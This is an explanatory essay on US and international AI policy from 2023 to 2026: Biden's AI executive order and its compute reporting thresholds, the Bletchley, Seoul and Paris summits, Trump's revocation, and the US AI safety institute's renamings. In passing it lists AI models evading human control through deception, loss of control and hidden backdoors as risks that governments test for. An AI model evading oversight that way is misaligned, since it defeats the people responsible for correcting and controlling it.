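# Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order and the Paris summit's move away from "safety"

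## What "AI safety" meant in Biden's order and at Bletchley

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the US government's first broad set of rules for artificial intelligence. Two days later, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Both the order and the summit made safety the stated aim of AI policy. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and on February 11 Vice President JD Vance told the third summit, in Paris, that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety.

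"AI safety" had three meanings in 2023, so it is not immediately clear what Trump and Vance were turning away from. The first was preventing a catastrophe involving a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. For example, someone might use the model to make a biological weapon, or its operators might lose control of it. The second was protecting people from everyday harms, such as biased hiring systems, leaks of private data and job losses. The third was national security, which includes keeping hostile states and criminals from stealing or exploiting powerful models. These meanings overlap, since a model that helps a terrorist engineer a pathogen is both a potential catastrophe and a security problem. But they call for different officials and rules, and a government can drop one while keeping another.

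### What Biden's order covered

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. Biden's order was about 20,000 words long, according to the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*.

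*Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, contains all three meanings of safety. The first of Biden's eight principles, that AI must be "safe and secure", covers testing along with dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy each have a separate, later principle, so the drafters labeled everyday harms as a matter of fairness and rights more than of "safety". The two categories overlap, though, because the order's definition of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, lists discriminatory outputs among the flaws to look for.

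Loss of control is a smaller part of Biden's order than the later arguments about it might suggest. As Narayanan and colleagues pointed out, the order never mentions artificial general intelligence or existential risk. It lists loss of control as one of several dangerous capabilities, in a definition on which most of the order's legal force depended.

### The reporting duty and its thresholds

That definition is of the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The drafters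 gave three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A model that refused to discuss pathogens still counted if it had the underlying capability, which makes sense given how cheaply a user with the weights (the model's parameters) can train refusals away.

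Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring ongoing reports to the government from companies that were developing models in this category or had shown an intent to do so. An executive order binds agencies, so Biden needed a statute to impose this duty on private firms. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information and action from companies for national defence. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the firms that would have to disclose.

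The reports had to cover current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, the physical and digital security around both, and the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write the testing guidance. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of the model to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order required companies to report on their tests and security but set no standard that either had to meet.

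A definition built on capability has a practical flaw, which is that nobody can measure what a model does before someone has trained it. Computing power is easier, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the use of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, on these grounds. Biden's order contained stand-in thresholds of this kind, to apply until the Commerce Department defined better ones:

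| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | more than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second |

Researchers estimate where a model falls using the formula operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, describes as the standard approximation. A token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to run the model forward (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

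Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a good test case, because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta reports the same figure. One of the strongest open models of mid-2024 therefore used slightly less than 40% of the computing power that would have triggered a report. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the reporting threshold. The model is well above the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10²⁵.

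The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so much smaller models can reach it. *UberWeb* estimates that a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train. A developer who used that much computation to train a model on DNA or protein sequences would have had to report it.

The cluster threshold measures speed, not total operations. Heim and Koessler give 312 trillion operations per second for one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the period, so an operator would have needed roughly 320,000 of them to reach it. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. Real training runs are slower, but the cluster rule still covered sites that could produce a reportable model in a matter of weeks.

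Probably no publicly released model exceeded the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations while the order stood. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its dataset with an estimated total above 10²⁶, and xAI released it in February 2025, weeks after the revocation. The order's best-known number was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, but a company could owe a report long before a release because the duty applied to planned and ongoing training.

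Narayanan and colleagues doubted that a compute threshold, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could anticipate how risky an individual model would be. They also noted that anyone can cheaply fine-tune an openly released model into something that behaves very differently, without having to file a new report. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and expect it to become a weaker one as algorithms improve. They want regulators to use it only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because section 4.2 was roughly that kind of filter, and Narayanan and colleagues accepted that the reports, taken together, could give the government a better picture of the risks.

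The order did not require companies to get a licence or any other permission to train or release a frontier model, and it gave no official the power to block a release. If a model did badly in a red-team test, the company had to report the result but could then sell the model. The order also gave the public little right to information. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) noted that no rule made companies disclose their training data sources or model size. Axios also judged that the order depended largely on the goodwill of tech companies. That is too strong for the reports, which the Defense Production Act made compulsory, but fair for what companies did about the dangers they reported.

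Biden's order was much broader in its aims than in what it forced companies to do. It addressed everyday harms mostly through federal agencies, which Biden told to enforce existing consumer and civil rights law and to monitor their own use of AI. The reports it required from AI developers covered weapons, hacking and human control of AI.

### Bletchley and the argument over the word

The governments that met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2 endorsed a joint text, which the British hosts published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China, the United States, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

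The Bletchley Declaration focused mainly on frontier AI. It named the risks of intentional misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", was most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". An earlier paragraph covers everyday harms, calling fairness, bias, privacy and human rights all critically important, but the agenda at the end of the text is about frontier risk. The declaration doesn't mention national security, which was prominent in Biden's order but had little place in a text that Washington and Beijing could both accept.

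In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks, develop risk-based policies in their own countries, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They set no limit on any model and created no inspectors or penalties. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The declaration also opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and endorses a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, so the summit series included the language of opportunity from its first day.

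On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed collaboration between governments and developers on testing. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release had not yet given the British testers that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

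US Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the summit's focus in a speech at the American embassy in London on November 1, the day before she joined the talks. In the speech, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she called profound threats that demand global action. She then turned to harms already under way. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that to define AI safety, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

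Harris's argument is of limited use for setting priorities. "Existential" refers to the survival of the species in the first case and to one person's life in the others, and she offered no way to divide money or testers between them. Her stronger point was that the second kind of harm already had victims. The speech also mattered politically, because in it the White House publicly endorsed the widest meaning of safety on the day the summit opened with a narrower one. Harris added that she and Biden rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

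### Two institutes and a set of promises

Each government set up a body that week to do the testing. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on October 26, according to the technology secretary's letter to Parliament, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), and it launched on November 2. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team then four months old. The institute was to test new models before and after release, for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its mission, as stated in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

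Harris announced the American counterpart in her London speech. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside NIST to support the work that Biden's order had just assigned to the department (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers. Neither announcement gave an institute the power to make a company hand over a model. The Trump administration later renamed the American institute.

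Companies made the most demanding promise of the period, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, at the second summit, in Seoul, that 16 firms had accepted them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Other organisations joined later.

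In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do as a model approached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

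Nothing in Biden's order went that far, but its reporting duty rested on a statute, while the Seoul promise was voluntary. Each company set its own thresholds, could revise its approach if it publicly explained why, and could withhold details that were too commercially sensitive. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement and said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

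The phrase "severe risks" suggests that the firms were thinking mainly of catastrophe, but they also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The word "safety" was still used loosely. In the same announcement, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, praised the industry for its growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias.

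Governments at Seoul also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's summary of their ministerial statement. Examples of such risks included AI helping someone carry out a chemical or biological attack and AI evading human oversight. The governments' proposals, like the companies' frameworks, were due before the summit in France.

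## What Trump's two orders revoked and what survived

When a president revokes an executive order, officials no longer have to follow its instructions. Unfinished tasks lapse, and so does any continuing duty that had no other legal basis. Reports that agencies have already published stay published, and regulations they have adopted under a statute stay in force until the agencies repeal them, which usually takes a new round of public notice and comment. A president cannot repeal a statute. Other executive orders on the same subject stay in force unless the president revokes them.

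Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) described Biden's AI order as "a raft of to-do items" for the federal government. Most of the items had deadlines of a year or less, so agencies had completed many of them when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Two orders, three days apart

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14148. The AI order is item (ggg) in a long list in section 2, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). Trump justified the revocations with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, and gave no reason related to AI. He later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

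Trump gave his reasons on January 23 in Executive Order 14179, which also created lasting confusion about which order had revoked Biden's. In section 1 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But no clause in it revokes anything by name, and section 5 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), credited the new order with revoking Biden's.

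Trump confirmed in a March 17 letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson that EO 14148 had revoked Biden's AI order. He wrote because Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and he told Johnson that the emergency remained in effect. Congress printed the letter with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

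### What the January 23 order did

EO 14179 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Of the three meanings "safety" had in 2023, the new policy statement includes only national security.

Trump also wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not define the phrase or attach a duty to it until July 2025, when he signed a separate order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the models that agencies buy.

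EO 14179 also gave Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving AI dominance. They had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that was or might be an obstacle to the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump did not specify which actions he meant, and Fortune (2025) noted that the order named no existing policy that was holding AI back.

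The review therefore left anything done under Biden's order in place until an official identified it as an obstacle and an agency acted. Three days earlier, EO 14148 had set up an overlapping review, under the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, that covered all 78 revoked documents.

EO 14179 gave specific instructions for only two documents. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had 60 days to revise its memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18. According to Government Technology, the memos guided federal agencies on managing the risks of AI, buying it and governing its use.

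### The case for revocation and the replies

Trump had promised the revocation for more than a year. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform, which called the order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Fortune (2024) noted that Vance, then Trump's running mate, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation.

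Much of the argument was about the burden on companies. In its fact sheet, the White House wrote of "onerous and unnecessary government control". Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME in 2024 that Biden's order forced officials to create "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators" and risked handing America's lead to China. Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to regulating "math, FLOPs and R&D". The order set its thresholds in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations.

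The reply is that the order's duties on developers were mainly to report, and that the general threshold was out of a small firm's reach. An Nvidia H100, the usual training chip of 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. So 10²⁶ operations take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, a company would have had to spend roughly $140 million on a single training run to cross the order's reporting threshold. Szabo's complaint makes more sense for biological models, because their lower threshold works out at about $140,000 on the same assumptions, which a small biotech company could spend. He also had a point that a government that collects reports may later decide to regulate what it reads in them, though Biden had not made such a rule.

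On China, TIME cited a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The poll is weak evidence about the order because respondents chose between two slogans, one of which sounds reckless, and the question did not concern reporting duties.

Other critics objected to Biden's use of an executive order. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objected that Biden had tried to write AI law "by executive decree". The complaint applies best to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, because Congress passed that law during the Korean War to keep the military supplied and did not mention software in it. Defenders could answer that asking companies for information is one of the milder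 uses of the act. Trump's first administration used it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators.

I think Thierer was largely right about the method, though his argument supports legislation more than it supports repeal.

Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on Biden's order, told TIME that the back and forth showed why Congress should pass a law, which "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy". More than 80 AI bills were before Congress at the time, but TIME expected few or none to pass.

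The order's passages on equity and discrimination gave some basis to the charge that it was ideological. But Biden set no rule on what a private company's chatbot could say, and the mandatory reports were about security risks. Fields-Meyer said it should worry every American if the Trump campaign thought such national security safeguards were "radical liberal ideas".

Both sides exaggerated the stakes. The White House described the reporting requirements in Biden's order as control over AI development. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero", but much of what Biden's officials had built did not depend on it.

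### Where each part ended up

| Part of Biden's AI policy | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers | EO 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Commerce Department's quarterly reporting rule | A proposal of September 2024 under the same act | Never took effect |
| Memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | EO 14110 and earlier statutes | OMB replaced both in April 2025 |
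| Finished agency reports | Each agency's own authority | Remain as documents, without the order behind them |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | A separate presidential document | Not on Trump's January 20 list, but subject to review |
| Data-centre order, EO 14141 | A separate executive order | Stood until Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department's authority over NIST | Survives under its third name |

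The reporting duty was the biggest loss. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have made companies report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. A final rule would have taken longer to undo. Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps the act's information-gathering powers in force. TIME had written that the loss might have no immediate effect, because most leading companies had agreed in Seoul to share safety-testing information voluntarily.

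Much more of the guidance in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda survived. On April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. The new guidance encourages faster adoption, but agencies must still test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. OMB dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Some protection from everyday harm therefore survived in the government's use of AI, where Biden had put most of it.

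Companies and researchers can still use the reports that agencies finished under Biden's order, even though Trump has revoked it. In July 2024, for example, NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, and another Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open model weights for now.

Biden's order had also required a national security memorandum on AI, which he issued on October 24, 2024. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Trump's January 20 order did not revoke it, but in section 3(c) he told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

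EO 14141, which Biden signed on January 14, 2025, covered building AI data centres on federal land. Trump left it off the list of orders he revoked on January 20. The omission was probably deliberate, since the list includes an order Biden signed two days after EO 14141, and the aim of building faster suited the new administration. Trump revoked EO 14141 on July 23, 2025, in his own order on data-centre permits.

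### The AI Safety Institute under two new names

The US AI Safety Institute survived Trump's revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST and could keep it there without Biden's order. The institute's August 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and did not need the order either.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He then assigned CAISI national security work, which included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,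 and chemical weapons". CAISI was also to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the institute's "core mission" continued (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. The list of tasks supports both readings, since testing for cyber and biological dangers carried over almost intact while bias, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content disappeared. Lutnick did not mention loss of control, though his wording ("such as") does not exclude it.

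The White House confirmed this narrower role on July 23, 2025, when it published the action plan that EO 14179 had called for. TIME (2025) described the plan as a 28-page strategy for winning a race to "global dominance". Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan kept model evaluation and gave CAISI a central role in it. CAISI was to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and to assess Chinese models. The plan also called for research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. It did not restore compulsory reports, and it directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk.

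CAISI's position became less stable in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. According to *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post report, he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), however, a department official said that the department had simply decided to go in another direction and had selected Chris Fall.

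Fall resigned in July after three months in the job, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, according to CyberScoop. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) judged the 2025 renaming "more than cosmetic" and linked it to a wider loosening of federal oversight.

By the time Fall left, CAISI had also stopped publishing its test results. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributed the halt to officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who wanted to wait until agencies had carried out an AI security order that Trump signed on June 2. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd raised the reported halt on June 26 with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science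 adviser. The halt outlasted the summer, and in November the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The second renaming came that autumn. In September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still do not follow the order.

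Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help run the centre six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost the job. In the AP story of November 8, two former officials similarly said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

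Critics told the AP that the White House might soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISSI would benefit from more money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. But without published results, outsiders have little way to tell whether anyone has altered a finding.

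## The Paris summit: from safety to action and opportunity

France took the word "safety" out of the third summit's name while Biden was still president. On May 21, 2024, the leaders at Seoul endorsed a text that referred to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The United States was one of its eleven parties, according to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Trump's second term began eight months later, so the French change came before it, although a heading in the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reads "Then came Trump and Paris".

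### Why France changed the subject

President Emmanuel Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, to prepare the summit. In July 2024 she told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people off "the front foot". She thought two summits had produced enough voluntary promises. She wanted to help countries without an AI industry get computing power, data and training. She doubted that a summit about red-teaming or frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens. She added that France did not yet know who would win the American election.

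Bouverot had already co-chaired a French government commission on AI, which reported in March 2024. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) found that the commission's report largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype. The commission also suggested that those risks were serving as an excuse for barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of a few dominant and mostly American companies. Its example was the requirement in Biden's order that American cloud providers report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign rivals, spy on them and reinforce American domination. Pouget remarked that the commission was apparently unimpressed that Biden had required reports from American developers too.

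France had an interest in protecting Mistral, a Paris start-up that publishes many of its models openly and was worth about $2 billion at the time. France had nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. This interest explains why France pressed the commission's argument so hard, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Working groups had been preparing the summit's programme since June 2024 in five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In a November 2024 note, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), France told its EU partners that its three priorities were a global platform to help countries build AI capacity, more environmentally sustainable AI, and more inclusive international governance. The risks listed in the note include misinformation, bias,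 malicious use and the digital divide, but not loss of control.

The summit covered safety within its "trust" track. In the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers called safety and security "central to trust" and promised work on cybersecurity and on serious risks from malicious use. Neuillé (2025) noted in *From Safety To Action* that France also announced INESIA, its counterpart to the British and American institutes, a week before the summit. So France still wanted to test AI systems, but it no longer wanted the summit to focus on testing or the dangers that justified it.

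Investment dominated the event, although it had no track of its own. Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France over the next few years. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, put the European total at €200 billion, including €150 billion pledged by companies and investors. The summit drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with the roughly 100 people admitted to Bletchley. The larger attendance suited a host seeking investors but made a precise agreement much harder to reach.

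### The safety report in the back room

An interim version of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report for the Bletchley governments had appeared for the Seoul summit. The first full version, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out on January 29, 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. It covers malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider social effects such as job losses. The UK government (2025), which provided the report's secretariat, expected it to "inform crucial discussions" in Paris.

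Accounts of the report's reception differ more in tone than in substance. The British page that hosts the report records only that it was presented in Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the discussion was "relegated to a back room". A second RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction" while the report's 100 scientists stood on the sidelines. The *AI Action Summit report* from the UN-backed AI for Good called Bengio's work "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules", and recorded that a former Chinese ambassador to London had suggested the label "TL;DR", or "too long; didn't read". Bengio was busy at the side events, some of them about loss of human control. He told Axios, in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh"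 at Paris' AI summit* (2025), that science called for leaders to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

RUSI also wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk. That is too strong, because the summit had a trust track and a cyber-crisis exercise for some 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists. The criticism is fairer when applied to the company frameworks and shared risk thresholds that were due by Paris. According to the press kit, the summit would "take stock" of the companies' commitments. Many of the firms did publish frameworks, CSIS reported, but none presented one at the main event, where they showed off new products. The final statement does not mention the thresholds. Voluntary commitments depend on someone asking in public whether companies have kept them, and the Paris organisers gave up the best occasion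 to do so.

### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on February 11, on his first foreign trip as vice president. He talked for about fifteen minutes and opened by saying that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but AI opportunity. He then set out four points, which appear in the transcript published as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025):

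1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration would keep AI "pro-worker", so that it created jobs in the United States.

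His main argument against regulation was that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He said the people who demand the strictest rules are very often those who already lead the market, so when a very large company asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whom it would help. The French commission had made nearly the same argument a year earlier, but about American incumbents.

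Regulation can give large companies an advantage because they can spread some fixed compliance costs, such as lawyers, audits and paperwork, over far more revenue than small ones can. Vance's example was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said had led some smaller firms to block European users. But the argument depends on how a government writes the rule. The general reporting threshold in Biden's order, for instance, was too high for a start-up to reach. Market leaders also sometimes oppose regulation, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did in 2024 with California's bill on frontier-model safety. Vance named no company that had sought regulation to protect itself, and he did not explain how a level playing field would fit with his first point, since America's lead rests largely on the incumbents he was warning about.

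Vance attacked two European laws by name, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He said the latter made companies police "so-called misinformation", and that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He never mentioned the AI Act, although its first provisions had taken effect nine days earlier. His complaint was broader than AI law, and much of it was about online speech.

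Vance was just as forceful on security. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence and surveillance, and that the administration would "block such efforts, full stop". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, to work with allies on this, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He warned other governments that buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He didn't name China, whose delegation was at the summit, but his examples were CCTV and 5G equipment.

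Vance used the word "safety" five times. In his opening, he set safety aside as a topic. Later he said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He used the word twice more when warning about incumbents. The last use came near the end, when he said that none of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

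That last remark deserves its place in any fair account of the speech, and most short quotations leave it out. It is also thin. Vance did not say which concerns would stay, or who would look after them. The rest of the speech has to supply the answer:

- **Catastrophe.** He set this sense aside. He did not deny that a frontier model could cause a disaster, but he never mentioned biological weapons or a system that escapes human control. Near the end he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. The comparison puts all the danger in the person holding the weapon. It has no room for a system that its own makers cannot control.
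- **Everyday harm.** He rejected most of the regulation that goes with this sense, above all rules on misinformation and privacy. He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online. Bias stayed on his list with a new meaning, since his example was image generators that drew a black George Washington. On jobs he offered workers "a seat at the table" and a flat assurance that AI "will never replace human beings".
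- **National security.** He kept this one and gave it more detail than any other danger in the speech.

Trump had made these same choices in EO 14179 three weeks earlier, so Vance announced no new policy in Paris. But he was addressing a new audience, governments that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and he told them in person that the United States no longer wanted to lead that effort and would resist some of their domestic policies.

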